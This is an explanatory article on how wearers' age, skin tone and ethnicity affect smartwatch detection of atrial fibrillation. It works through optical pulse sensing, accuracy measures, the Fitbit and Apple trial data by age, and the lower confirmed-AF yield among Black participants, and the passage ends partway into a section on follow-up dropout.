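# How age, sex, skin tone and ethnicity affect atrial fibrillation detection by wearable devices

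## How a wearable detects atrial fibrillation and where the wearer's traits enter

In atrial fibrillation (AF), the heart's upper chambers, the atria, beat chaotically, which makes the pulse irregular. It is the most common lasting heart rhythm disorder, and *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who have it at 59.7 million worldwide. Smartwatches, fitness bands and phone apps now screen for AF, mostly by shining light into the skin and timing the pulse. How well this works can depend on the wearer's age, sex, skin tone and ethnicity.

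AF matters mainly because it can cause a stroke. Blood that pools in the quivering atria can clot, and the clot can travel to the brain and block an artery. People with AF have about five times the usual risk of such a stroke, according to Ding (2024), in *Photoplethysmography based atrial fibrillation detection*. Pereira and colleagues (2020), in an earlier review with the same main title, linked one stroke in five to AF, while Chen and colleagues attribute to AF about a third of strokes caused by a blocked artery. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, prevent many of these strokes but cause more bleeding.

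Doctors diagnose AF from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In a normal beat, the ECG shows a small bump, called the P wave, when the atria activate, followed by a tall spike when the main pumping chambers activate. In AF, the P waves are missing and the spikes come at intervals with no pattern.

AF can be hard to detect because an ECG has to be running during an episode. According to Ding, 25 to 35 percent of people with AF feel nothing, and many have it only in episodes that stop by themselves within a week. Vehkaoja, Saarinen and Hernesniemi note in *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* that early AF usually comes and goes. In almost a quarter of cases, a stroke is the first sign of AF, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Smartwatches and Atrial Fibrillation*.

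A device worn for months is more likely to catch AF than a short recording in a clinic. Beermann and Duncker (2026), in *Wearable Arrhythmia Detection*, cite the randomized EQUAL trial, in which six months of smartwatch monitoring detected new AF in 9.6 percent of older people at raised risk of stroke, compared with 2.3 percent under standard care. But smartwatches still miss episodes. Uhe (2026), in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*, discusses a trial of two smartwatches in patients who had recently had a stroke, in which detection depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long the patients wore the watch. Stump, Brügger and Badertscher (2026), in *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, knew of no published trial that had tested whether finding AF with a smartwatch prevents strokes.

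### From light to alert

The optical method, photoplethysmography (PPG), measures the pulse from changes in the light that skin reflects or transmits. LEDs on the underside of a watch shine light, usually green, into the wrist, and a sensor beside them measures how much returns. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small vessels. The extra blood absorbs more light, so the reflected light dims slightly and then recovers.

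Most of the returning light carries no information about the beat, because skin, fat and non-pulsing blood reflect a steady amount. Engineers call the pulsing part of the signal AC and the steady part DC, and they measure the strength of the pulse signal by the AC/DC ratio. If the sensor reads 1,000 units on average and the reading swings by 10 units with each beat, the ratio is 1 percent. A smaller swing is harder to distinguish from noise.

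Noise comes mainly from movement. In *Atrial Fibrillation Detection from Wrist Photoplethysmography Signals Using Smartwatches*, Bashar, Han and colleagues (2019) tested a detector on 37 people, ten of them with AF, who wore a Samsung research wristband while they sat, walked, climbed stairs and waved their arms. The software cut the signal into 30-second windows and put each through two checks. One used the band's motion sensor. The other measured how much of the signal's energy lay in its two strongest frequencies, because distortion spreads the energy across other frequencies. Of 2,394 windows, 314 passed. The other 87 percent went unused, partly because the volunteers spent so much of the session moving. But Bashar and colleagues also observed that the signal can be poor when the arm is still, and they gave a loose band and darker skin as the main reasons.

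Commercial watches avoid part of the problem of movement by limiting when they take readings. Apple (2020) describes a watch that takes one every two to four hours, and only if the wearer is still enough.

Software marks the peak of each pulse wave in the remaining windows and measures the time between consecutive peaks. This series of intervals is called a tachogram. The table below shows three invented tachograms, in milliseconds. All three average 800 milliseconds, or 75 beats a minute, so heart rate alone would not distinguish them.

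| Rhythm | Intervals between beats (ms) | Change from each interval to the next (ms) | RMSSD (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 800, 810, 795, 805, 800, 790 | +10, −15, +10, −5, −10 | 10 |
| Irregular, as in AF | 620, 910, 1040, 700, 580, 950 | +290, +130, −340, −120, +370 | 271 |
| Regular with one early beat | 800, 800, 500, 1100, 800, 800 | 0, −300, +600, −300, 0 | 329 |

The last column shows the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD), a common measure of irregularity. It is the square root of the average squared change from one interval to the next. For the regular rhythm, the squared changes are 100, 225, 100, 25 and 100. They average 110, and the square root of 110 is about 10. For the irregular rhythm, the squared changes average 73,580, which gives an RMSSD of 271.

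A threshold anywhere between those two values would separate them, but it would also flag the third rhythm, in which a healthy heart beats once too early and then pauses. A single early beat raises RMSSD much less in a 30-second window than among six intervals, but a heart that produces many early beats still has a high RMSSD. Bashar and colleagues divided RMSSD by the average interval and combined the result with sample entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a series is. They classified a window as AF if the weighted average of the two reached 0.94. Early beats still caused some false alarms, so the team added a separate check for them.

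Neural networks can replace such a rule. Of the 57 studies Ding reviewed, 17 used statistical rules of roughly this kind, 18 used machine learning on hand-picked features, and 22 used deep learning, often on the raw waveform. A convolutional network, the most common type, passes many small filters along the signal, and training adjusts the filters until their output separates AF from other recordings. Such a network can use the height and shape of each pulse as well as the timing. Apple moved its feature to newer machine learning methods in early 2022.

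In the scheme that Apple described in 2020, the watch alerts the wearer only after several irregular readings. An irregular tachogram makes the watch take more of them as often as it can, at least 15 minutes apart. If five out of six consecutive tachograms are irregular within 48 hours, the wearer gets a notification, but two regular ones before that point reset the count. Five readings at that spacing take at least an hour, so a single brief episode cannot trigger an alert. The American College of Cardiology therefore warns doctors not to assume that the watch will detect every episode.

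A PPG alert has to be followed by an ECG, because PPG records the pulse at the wrist and cannot show the absence of P waves that defines AF. European and American guidelines, as Stump and colleagues summarize them, require a physician-reviewed ECG for diagnosis, and an optical alert alone does not justify starting anticoagulants.

Some watches can record that ECG themselves. The optical sensor works in the background, but to take an ECG the wearer opens an app and touches the watch with a finger of the other hand for about 30 seconds, which closes an electrical circuit across the body. The result resembles one of the twelve views, or leads, of a hospital ECG. The ECG doesn't use light, so skin pigment cannot weaken the signal by absorbing light. In a comparison of five devices that Stump and colleagues cite, the automatic software classified 17 to 26 percent of recordings as inconclusive,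 though cardiologists could read 95 percent of those.

### How researchers score a detector

Bashar and colleagues compared the result for each of their 314 clean windows with a simultaneous ECG. The counts before any correction for early beats were as follows.

| | Detector flags AF | Detector does not flag AF |
|---|---|---|
| ECG shows AF | 52 | 3 |
| ECG does not show AF | 11 | 248 |

Sensitivity is the share of true AF that the detector flags, here 52 of 55, or 94.5 percent. Specificity is the share of non-AF that it does not flag, here 248 of 259, or 95.8 percent. Each measure uses only one row of the table.

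The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true AF, here 52 of 63, or 82.5 percent. It is calculated from both rows, so it changes with the base rate, which is how common AF is in a group. The base rate here was high, at 55 of 314 windows, or 17.5 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 18 percent.

Trials that send alerts to the public need one more measure, because many people who get an alert never go for the ECG. The diagnostic yield is the share of all people alerted who have confirmed AF, counting those who never complete follow-up as unconfirmed. Suppose 100 people receive an alert, 40 of them wear an ECG patch, and the patch shows AF in 30. The yield is 30 percent, although 75 percent of those tested had AF. A group that drops out of follow-up more often will have a lower yield even if the watch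 works equally well for everyone.

Most detectors give each recording a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate AF from non-AF recordings, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random AF recording scores higher than a random non-AF recording, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two AF recordings score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-AF recordings score 0.7 and 0.2, the AF recording scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

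Aschbacher and colleagues, whose experiment Ding lists, compared three detection methods using recordings from 51 patients. A simple statistical model based on RMSSD and pulse intervals reached an AUROC of 0.72, a neural network given sequences of 35 heartbeats reached 0.95, and a neural network given the raw waveform reached 0.98. The test group had only eleven patients, so the difference between the two networks means little, but chance is a less likely explanation for the simple model's lower score.

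A single threshold can work poorly for some groups even when the AUROC is high. If one group's scores are all a little lower, many of its cases can fall below the shared threshold, even if every case in that group scores higher than every non-case.

### Where the wearer's traits enter

The wearer's traits can affect the result through the strength of the optical signal, other heart rhythms that resemble AF, the base rate of AF, and the mix of people in the data used to build and test the detector.

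Skin tone can affect signal strength because melanin, the skin's pigment, absorbs green light. Ding adds obesity to the traits that can make PPG less reliable. Apple's watches compensate for weak signals by adjusting the lamp's current, the sensor's gain and the sampling rate. When a signal is weak, the software may discard that window of data instead of misclassifying it, and the wearer then goes unmonitored for longer without knowing it. Ding found that 54 percent of the reviewed studies excluded poor signals, and objects that this delays detection and can inflate the reported performance. This is a particular problem when comparing groups, because if a detector discards twice as many windows from one group, the sensitivity computed on the remaining windows won't reflect that difference.

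Premature beats are the main rhythm disturbance that can be mistaken for AF, and Chen and colleagues point out that they are common in older adults. Older wearers are therefore more likely to have both AF and a rhythm that resembles it. Software can filter out some of the false positives. Bashar and colleagues plotted successive changes in heart rate against one another, so that repeated premature beats formed a recognizable kite shape. Adding this check reduced false positives from 11 to 5 and missed windows from 3 to 1. Premature beats can also cause errors when the device records an ECG. When Apple tested its ECG app on people with frequent premature atrial beats, the app left about a fifth of the recordings unclassified and labeled nearly a quarter of the rest as AF.

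The base rate of AF differs greatly between groups. Ding puts it at 1 to 2 percent in the general population. Pereira and colleagues give 10 to 17 percent for people aged 80 and over, and report that AF is more common in men than in women and in white people than in others. A detector can therefore have different PPVs in two groups even if it treats their signals identically.

The make-up of the data is the least visible of the four places where the wearer's traits enter. In the study by Väliaho and colleagues, one of the 57 on Ding's list, the patients with AF averaged 72 years and those with a normal rhythm 58. Older arteries are stiffer and change the shape of the pulse wave, so a network trained on the raw waveforms of two such groups could score well partly by distinguishing older from younger patients. Test data have the same weakness. Bashar and colleagues checked their detector on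 a second set of recordings from nine healthy men. This test could reveal false alarms in similar men, but not missed AF or how the detector performs in women. Three of the 57 studies touched on whether performance differed between groups of people.

### Skin tone, race and ethnicity

Skin tone is the physical pigmentation of the skin. Researchers often record it on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Dermatologists originally defined these types by how skin reacts to sunlight. A spectrophotometer measures skin tone more directly. Race and ethnicity are social categories, usually self-reported, and they correlate only loosely with skin tone. Two people who both describe themselves as Black, or as Hispanic, may differ widely in how much green light their wrists absorb.

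Skin tone can affect the optical signal, while race and ethnicity can be associated with differences in how common atrial fibrillation is, in other illnesses, or in who reaches the confirming ECG. If a trial records only race, a gap in detection between groups therefore cannot be attributed to optics. Finding no gap does not rule out an effect of skin tone either, because the results for each racial category may average over light and dark skin.

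Apple tested its optical algorithm on 1.3 million tachograms from 1,124 people, whose skin tone it measured by Fitzpatrick type and by spectrophotometer. It reported no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between skin tones. But just under 5 percent of the people, about 55, had type VI skin. Sensitivity in that group can be measured only in those who had AF, and Apple does not say how many did.

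### What a pooled average contains

Published figures for how well smartwatches detect AF are usually in the mid-90s percent. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 studies with about 17,000 participants and found a sensitivity of 95 percent (95% confidence interval 92 to 97). It reports a specificity of 97 percent in the abstract and about 96 percent in the results.

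These numbers combine results from optical detection and watch ECGs, and they come largely from patients. The median age was 66.5, and in several of the studies about half the participants had AF, many of whom were in hospital being treated for it. Some studies excluded poor recordings from their results. In one test of an Amazfit watch, 45 percent of the optical recordings were of low quality, compared with 13 percent of the ECGs. Barrera and colleagues also defined a false positive as an alert during normal rhythm, so it is unclear how alerts triggered by other irregular rhythms were counted. A statistical test found borderline evidence that small studies with unfavorable results were missing.

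The individual results also varied widely. Sensitivity was 97 percent for Samsung watches and 66 percent for a Fitbit tested in only one study, and chance accounted for almost none of the variation between studies. To explain the variation, Barrera and colleagues examined the brand and generation of the watch, the sensing technology and the size of the study, but they did not break the results down by age, sex, skin tone or ethnicity. Watches could have an overall sensitivity of 95 percent and still miss many more cases in some groups. For example, they could catch 97 percent of cases in nine-tenths of the people with AF and 77 percent in the remaining tenth.

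## Age: what the Fitbit and Apple trials show

In the two largest American trials of AF alerts, participants aged 65 and over received several times as many alerts as younger ones, but their alerts were no more likely to be correct. This is surprising because AF is much more common in old age, and PPV should rise with the base rate. One reason is that the trials measured PPV only in people who had already had one alert. Another may be that older hearts produce more of the premature beats that resemble AF.

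### The Fitbit Heart Study

*Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that enrolled 455,699 Fitbit owners in the United States, entirely online, between May and October 2020. Participants had to be at least 22 and to confirm that they had no diagnosis of AF, took no anticoagulants and had no pacemaker or defibrillator. Their median age was 47, and 12 percent were 65 or over. Women made up 71 percent of participants, and white people 73 percent. The trial had no comparison group. Fitbit paid for the trial and developed the algorithm, and researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did the statistics.

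The algorithm uses pulse data only from periods when the motion sensor shows that the wearer is still. It divides the data into five-minute tachograms, each overlapping the next by half. The wearer gets an alert only if 11 consecutive tachograms are irregular, which means the pulse has to stay irregular for 30 minutes.

The app invited everyone who got an alert to a video visit with a doctor. Those eligible then received an ECG patch by mail and wore it for a week. The table shows how many people in each age group reached each step. The counts for people aged 65 and over come from the American Heart Association's *Fitbit Heart Study* (2021), and subtracting them from the totals gives the counts for people under 65.

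| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 398,829 | 56,870 | 455,699 |
| Received an alert | 2,658 (0.7%) | 2,070 (3.6%) | 4,728 (1.0%) |
| Returned a usable ECG patch | 635 | 422 | 1,057 |
| Had AF on the patch | 199 (31.3%) | 141 (33.4%) | 340 (32.2%) |
| Had another alert while wearing the patch, with a readable ECG | 126 | 99 | 225 |
| Had AF at the time of that alert (PPV) | 125 (99.2%) | 96 (97.0%) | 221 (98.2%) |

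People aged 65 and over made up an eighth of the participants but received 44 percent of the alerts. Their PPV of 97.0 percent (95% confidence interval 91.4 to 99.4) was slightly lower than that of younger people, but chance could easily explain the difference, because there were three false alerts in the older group and one in the younger group.

A patch that records no AF does not prove the first alert false, because AF comes and goes and participants put on the patch a median of 18.6 days after the alert. Lubitz and colleagues therefore think that more than 32 percent of these people had AF. For comparison, they cite earlier studies in which people with no prior alert wore a patch for two weeks, and at most about 5 percent were found to have AF.

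Most people who got an alert never returned a patch. The diagnostic yield, which counts them as unconfirmed, was 7.2 percent overall, 6.8 percent in the older group and 7.5 percent in the younger one. More of the older group's patches showed AF, but its yield was lower because only 20 percent of older people with an alert returned a usable patch, compared with 24 percent of younger people. The doctors excluded 142 people at the first visit because they already had an AF diagnosis or took anticoagulants, and others dropped out because they took the alert to their own doctor.

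In an exploratory analysis, Lubitz and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 67.6 percent, as 230 of the 340 people with AF on the patch had another alert during the same week. The specificity was 98.4 percent. The algorithm missed cases partly because it works only when the wearer is still. Participants wore the device for a median of 23 hours a day, but it collected usable data for only about eight, mostly during sleep. Of the 340 people, 75 had AF only during waking hours and 23 had it only during sleep.

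Detection also depended on episode length. The longest episode lasted a median of seven hours among all 340 people with AF on the patch, and 11 hours among those who had another alert. All 340 had already triggered the 30-minute rule at least once, so sensitivity is probably well below 67.6 percent in people who have AF only in short bursts.

### The Apple Heart Study

The Apple trial came first and had much the same design. Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, used an iPhone app to recruit 419,297 Apple Watch owners over eight months, all of whom reported that they did not have AF. They were younger than Fitbit's participants, with a mean age of 41 and about 6 percent aged 65 or over.

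The Apple Watch sent an alert if five out of six tachograms within 48 hours were irregular. Each tachogram lasted one minute, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, a review that compares Apple's rule with Fitbit's. Five minutes of irregular pulse spread over an hour or more could therefore trigger an Apple alert, whereas a Fitbit alert required 30 continuous minutes.

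In the Apple trial, 2,161 participants (0.52 percent) received an alert. The rate was 3.2 percent among those aged 65 and over. Moss, a heart rhythm specialist who reviewed the results after they were first presented in 2019, gives rates of about 0.37 percent for ages 40 to 54 and 0.16 percent for ages 22 to 39. The oldest participants were therefore about 20 times as likely to get an alert as the youngest. Fitbit's overall alert rate was twice Apple's, but the rates were close among people aged 65 and over, at 3.6 percent for Fitbit and 3.2 percent for Apple. Part of the overall difference arose because a larger share of Fitbit's participants were older.

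Of the 2,161 people alerted, 945 completed a first video visit, 658 received a patch and 450 returned one with usable data. The patch showed AF in 153 of them, or 34 percent. The diagnostic yield was 7.1 percent, almost the same as Fitbit's.

Eighty-six people had another alert while wearing the patch, and 72 of them were in AF at the time. The PPV was therefore 84 percent (95 percent confidence interval 76 to 92, according to Medicom's 2020 conference report). Among people aged 65 and over, the PPV was 78 percent. The PPV of a single irregular tachogram, which does not by itself cause an alert, was 71 percent overall and 60 percent in the older group.

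The difference between age groups in the PPV of alerts is weak evidence. Based on Moss's figures and the number of older people who returned a patch, about 32 of them had another alert, and about 25 of those alerts (78 percent) were correct. That leaves 47 correct alerts out of 54 in younger people, or 87 percent. With groups this small, the nine-point difference could easily be chance. There are more single tachograms, and they show a similar gap, but many come from the same people, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent readings would.

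Moss also calculated that 47 percent of people with AF on the patch had another alert that week, as did 40 percent of those aged 65 and over. Perez and colleagues had cautioned, in a passage MedTech Dive quotes, that they did not design the trial to measure sensitivity. Someone whose only episode that week lasted 20 minutes counts as a missed case in this calculation, although the rule could not have caught that episode.

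Surveys at the end of both trials also suggest that many cases went undetected. In the Apple trial, 404 of the 929 respondents who had received an alert reported a new diagnosis of AF, as did 3,070 of the 293,015 who had not. In the Fitbit trial, 454 people with an alert and 2,363 without one reported a new diagnosis. Nobody checked these reports against medical records, and some episodes may have occurred when people weren't wearing the device. The surveys do not show whether the devices missed more AF in older people. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, a perspective article on smartwatch alerts, describes the sensitivity of smartwatches in different populations as unknown.

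### How common AF is at different ages

The estimate of 10 to 17 percent for people aged 80 and over, from the review by Pereira and colleagues, includes people who already have a diagnosis. Both trials excluded such people, so the relevant base rate for an alert is the rate of undiagnosed AF.

Screening finds more undiagnosed AF when people are monitored for longer. *Ethical Challenges With Smartwatch-Based Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* cites a review by Lowres and colleagues in which screening found undiagnosed AF in 1.4 percent of people over 65. In *Smartphone and wearable detected atrial arrhythmias in Older Adults*, a study in Germany, Poland and Spain, 882 people with an average age of 71 wore an optical wristband. It detected atrial arrhythmias lasting at least six minutes in 44 of them (5 percent) within four weeks, and in 53 within eight weeks. Some of these detections may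 have been false.

Undiagnosed AF is much rarer in young adults. In the Apple trial, only 0.16 percent of participants aged 22 to 39 got an alert, and some of those alerts were false.

### Deriving PPV from the base rate

The effect of these differences on PPV follows from counting. Call the base rate p. In a group of N people, p × N have AF, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other (1 − p) × N do not have AF, and the detector wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the PPV, and N cancels because it appears in every term:

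PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table applies this to 100,000 people and a detector with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 99 percent.

| Base rate | People with AF | True alerts | People without AF | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 200 | 190 | 99,800 | 998 | 16% |
| 1.4% | 1,400 | 1,330 | 98,600 | 986 | 57% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 95,000 | 950 | 83% |
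| 32% | 32,000 | 30,400 | 68,000 | 680 | 98% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes across the first three rows, because nearly everyone in each is free of AF, while the number of true alerts rises 25-fold. With the same watch, five in six alerts would therefore be false among young adults with a base rate of 0.2 percent, compared with one in six among older people with a base rate of 5 percent.

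At low base rates, the PPV depends heavily on specificity, which is hard to measure precisely. Apple later tested its alerts in a study of people with and without a history of AF, who wore the watch and an ECG patch for up to 13 days. According to Innolitics, a site that reposts summaries from the US Food and Drug Administration, the watch flagged 124 of 140 people with AF and 2 of 292 without it, for a sensitivity of 88.6 percent and a specificity of 99.3 percent. These values give a PPV of 21 percent at a base rate of 0.2 percent and 87 percent at a base rate of 5 percent. But with only two false alarms in 292 people, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 2.5 percent. At the 0.2 percent base rate, the PPV would be 68 percent with the lowest of those rates and 7 percent with the highest.

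### Why PPV did not rise with age in the trials

Neither trial measured the PPV of a first alert, because no participant was wearing an ECG patch when it came. The published PPVs are for later alerts, in participants who had already had one alert and were then wearing the patch. In the Fitbit trial, 32 percent of participants who wore the patch after a first alert had AF on it, which corresponds to the last row of the table.

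The first alert also removed most of the difference in base rate between the age groups. Among people who returned a patch, 31.3 percent of those under 65 and 33.4 percent of those 65 and over had AF. With the example detector, these base rates give PPVs of 97.7 and 97.9 percent, so a detector that worked identically at all ages would have shown no visible rise in PPV with age. Lubitz and colleagues warn more generally that their PPV and those of the earlier trials may be higher than the PPV of a first alert in the general population.

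People who have had one alert are also more prone to false alerts. According to the routine patch reports, 11 of the 717 Fitbit participants without AF (1.5 percent) had another alert during the week they wore the patch. In the whole trial, only 1.0 percent of participants had any alert, true or false, over about four months. Specificity is therefore lower in the patch group than in the general population, and AF is far more common. The lower specificity reduces PPV and the higher base rate raises it, so the trial data can't be used to work out how far the PPV of a first alert falls below 98 percent.

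The patch results allow a rough check on whether false first alerts become more common with age. If everyone whose patch showed no AF had received a false alert, and the people who returned patches were typical of everyone alerted, then 2.4 percent of the older participants and 0.5 percent of the younger ones received false alerts. Both figures are too high, because the patches missed some intermittent AF. But the roughly fivefold difference would shrink much only if the patches missed a larger share of cases in older people, or if the people who returned them were not typical. A higher rate of false alerts in older people would offset their higher base rate of AF, and could explain why the share with AF on the patch was nearly the same in both age groups.

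### Premature beats

Moss suspected that premature beats caused the lower PPV in Apple's older participants. These beats can start in the atria or in the ventricles, the main pumping chambers, and both kinds become more frequent with age.

The Apple trial gives some support to this idea. Of the 297 people whose patch showed no AF, 40 percent had another rhythm disturbance, and frequent premature atrial beats were among the most common, according to MedCity News (2021). Apple also analyzed an earlier subset of the trial in which 57 people had another alert while wearing the patch. Of these, 45 had AF, and 11 of the other 12 had another clinically relevant arrhythmia. Neither analysis separates older from younger participants.

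Bacevicius, Abramikas and colleagues tested the effect of premature beats directly in the DoubleCheck-AF study, reported in *High Specificity Wearable Device With Photoplethysmography and Six-Lead Electrocardiography for Atrial Fibrillation* (2022). At a hospital in Vilnius, they used a prototype wristband to record the pulse of 121 patients in AF, 95 with a steady normal rhythm and 128 with a normal rhythm and frequent premature beats (a median of 6.2 a minute). A continuous ECG served as the reference.

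The optical algorithm flagged 94.2 percent of the patients in AF. It flagged none of the 95 patients with a steady rhythm, so its specificity would have been 100 percent if they had been the only comparison group. It wrongly flagged seven of the 128 patients with premature beats, which lowered the overall specificity to 96.9 percent. The specificity within the premature-beat group was 94.5 percent, which would give a PPV of about 48 percent at a base rate of 5 percent.

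The average ages of the three groups were 66, 64 and 67, so age cannot explain why all seven false alarms occurred in one group. Within that group, false alarms occurred in 4 of the 40 patients with mainly atrial premature beats (10 percent) and 3 of the 88 with mainly ventricular ones (3 percent), but with so few cases the difference is uncertain. The patients with false alarms also tended to have more premature beats, with a median of 13.2 a minute compared with 5.6 in the rest of the group.

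None of the seven had bigeminy or trigeminy, in which every second or third beat comes early. The algorithm includes a step to detect and suppress bigeminy. Premature beats at unpredictable moments are harder to filter out because the intervals between beats have no regular pattern.

*Impact of recording length and other arrhythmias on atrial fibrillation detection* (Liao, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a study in Taiwan, found that training can reduce the problem. The researchers first built a detector from smartwatch recordings of 116 patients undergoing treatment for AF. On 25-beat segments, it separated AF from normal rhythm with an AUROC of 0.968. When they added recordings from 38 other patients with frequent premature beats, the AUROC fell to 0.926.

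Adjusting the model raised the AUROC to 0.961, recovering most of the lost accuracy. The researchers then added features that describe patterns in the intervals, such as how strongly each interval correlates with each of the next two. With these features and a different type of model, the AUROC returned to 0.968 and the specificity rose from 88.5 to 93.5 percent. However, 3,210 of the added segments contained ventricular premature beats and only 111 contained atrial ones, so there is good evidence that accuracy recovers for segments with ventricular premature beats but very little that it does for those with atrial ones.

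The patients with ventricular premature beats in this study averaged 56 years old, ten years younger than the patients in Vilnius. Younger wearers with frequent premature beats can have the same false alarms. Age matters here because it makes premature beats more common, so a detector that handled them well could remove much of older wearers' disadvantage.

### Stiffer arteries and a steadier heartbeat

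Age also changes the pulse wave. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave along the arteries, and part of it reflects back where they branch and narrow. In young people the reflected wave arrives late enough to form a second, smaller bump after the main peak. Stiff arteries carry both waves faster, so in many older people the reflected wave arrives earlier and merges with the main peak. The pulse wave then looks rounder, and the second bump fades or disappears.

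A rounder peak should matter little to a detector that uses only the time between peaks. It is harder to locate exactly, which could shift an interval by some milliseconds, but in AF successive intervals often differ by a hundred milliseconds or more. The change in shape is more likely to affect a neural network that reads the whole waveform.

The normal heartbeat also becomes steadier with age. The heart speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out, and this variation is strongest in the young. It can make a healthy young person's tachogram look irregular, so Bacevicius and colleagues built a filter for it into their algorithm. Because older people have less of this variation, AF should stand out more in them, at least in those without many premature beats.

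The trials have not established that either change affects detection. Neither the Fitbit nor the Apple trial measured arterial stiffness, and their results by age combine any effect of the pulse wave with the effects of premature beats and of differences in who returned a patch. *Accuracy and Usability of a Novel Algorithm for Detection of Irregular Pulse* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2019) shows that an optical detector can work well in older people. The 40 participants had an average age of 71, and the algorithm reached a sensitivity of 98.2 percent and a specificity of 98.1 percent. But these results come from the same small set of clean Samsung recordings that Bashar and colleagues analyzed. All the participants were white, 80 percent were men, and there was no younger group for comparison.

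### A randomized trial in people aged 65 and over

The EQUAL trial tested whether giving older people a smartwatch leads to more AF diagnoses. Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues (*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*, January 2026) randomly assigned 437 patients at two Dutch centers to six months with a watch or to standard care. The patients had no history of AF, but all were at least 65 (median age 75) and had other risk factors for stroke.

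Patients in the watch group wore an Apple Watch Series 5 or 8 for at least 12 hours a day, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026). According to NEJM Clinician, they recorded a 30-second ECG on the watch whenever it alerted them or they felt symptoms, and clinicians reviewed each recording within 24 hours. Patients in the control group saw their doctors as usual and later reported any new diagnosis.

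AF was diagnosed in 21 of 219 people with a watch and 5 of 218 without one. The difference was 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.7), or about one extra diagnosis for every 14 people who wore a watch for six months. The rate of diagnosis was 4.4 times as high in the watch group, but this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.7 to 11.7) because the control group had only five cases. Episodes without symptoms were detected only in the watch group. Apple lent the watches, and two of the researchers disclosed ties to the company (HealthDay, 2026).

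These results do not show the sensitivity of the optical alerts at this age, because the watch group recorded an ECG only after an alert or symptoms. Episodes that caused neither went uncounted, and some of the 21 diagnoses may have followed symptoms rather than an alert. The trial had no younger participants, so it also cannot show whether the watch works better or worse in older people. It was too small to measure an effect on strokes. *The Heartline Experience* describes a much larger study, Heartline, which randomized 34,244 Americans aged 65 and over to a watch or no watch to study diagnosis, treatment and outcomes.

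EQUAL avoided the delay of more than two weeks that weakened follow-up in the Fitbit trial. A person who can record an ECG within minutes of an alert is more likely to capture the AF that caused it. An immediate ECG can also show that an alert was false. In the Vilnius study, cardiologists who read the wristband's own ECG recognized a normal rhythm in six of the seven patients whose premature beats the optical algorithm had misclassified as AF.

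## Ethnicity: why few Black participants with alerts had atrial fibrillation confirmed

In the Fitbit trial, the ECG patch confirmed AF in 293 of the 3,812 white participants who had received an alert (7.7 percent), but in only 4 of the 180 Black participants who had (2.2 percent). Li, Luo and Zhang highlighted these counts in a scoping review (a survey of what a field's studies cover) and noted that the trial had reported neither a formal test of the difference nor accuracy by race.

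The yield among Black participants is based on only four confirmed cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 5.6 percent. The interval for white participants runs from 6.9 to 8.6 percent. If the true yields were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one trial in a hundred, so the gap is probably real, but its size is much less certain. The white yield was 3.5 times the Black yield, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 9.2, and three more confirmed cases among Black participants would have reduced the ratio to about two. Subtracting both groups from the trial's totals leaves 43 confirmed cases among 736 alerted people of other or unrecorded race or ethnicity, a yield of 5.8 percent.

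Diagnostic yield can be lower in one group than in another for at least three reasons: more people drop out after the alert, fewer have AF to begin with, or more of the alerts are false. These figures alone therefore don't show that the device is less accurate on Black wearers.

### What goes into the yield

The yield is the share of alerted people who return a usable patch, multiplied by the share of those patches that show AF. For the whole trial:

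1,057/4,728 × 340/1,057 = 22.4% × 32.2% = 7.2%

The number of patches cancels out, so calculating the yield doesn't require it. For the same reason, the yield alone doesn't determine its two factors. The table shows four combinations that give 4 confirmed cases among 180 alerted people.

| Usable patches returned | Share of the 180 who returned one | Share of patches showing AF |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7% | 33% |
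| 20 | 11% | 20% |
| 30 | 17% | 13% |
| 40 | 22% | 10% |

In the top row, AF is as common on patches returned by Black participants as on anyone else's, but Black participants are less than a third as likely to return one, which would be a failure of follow-up. In the bottom row, they return patches at the usual rate, but AF is less than a third as common on them. That would point to a lower base rate of AF or to the detector.

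The yield also leaves out AF found by doctors outside the trial. Lubitz and colleagues report that among 791 people who had an alert, skipped the trial's video visit and answered the closing survey, 198 reported a new AF diagnosis. All of them count as unconfirmed. A group that prefers to take an alert to its own doctors will therefore have a lower yield, even if those doctors find AF just as often.

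### Dropping out after the alert

Only 35 percent of people alerted in the Fitbit trial completed the first video visit. Those who did were more likely to be white than those who did not, though Lubitz and colleagues call the differences modest.

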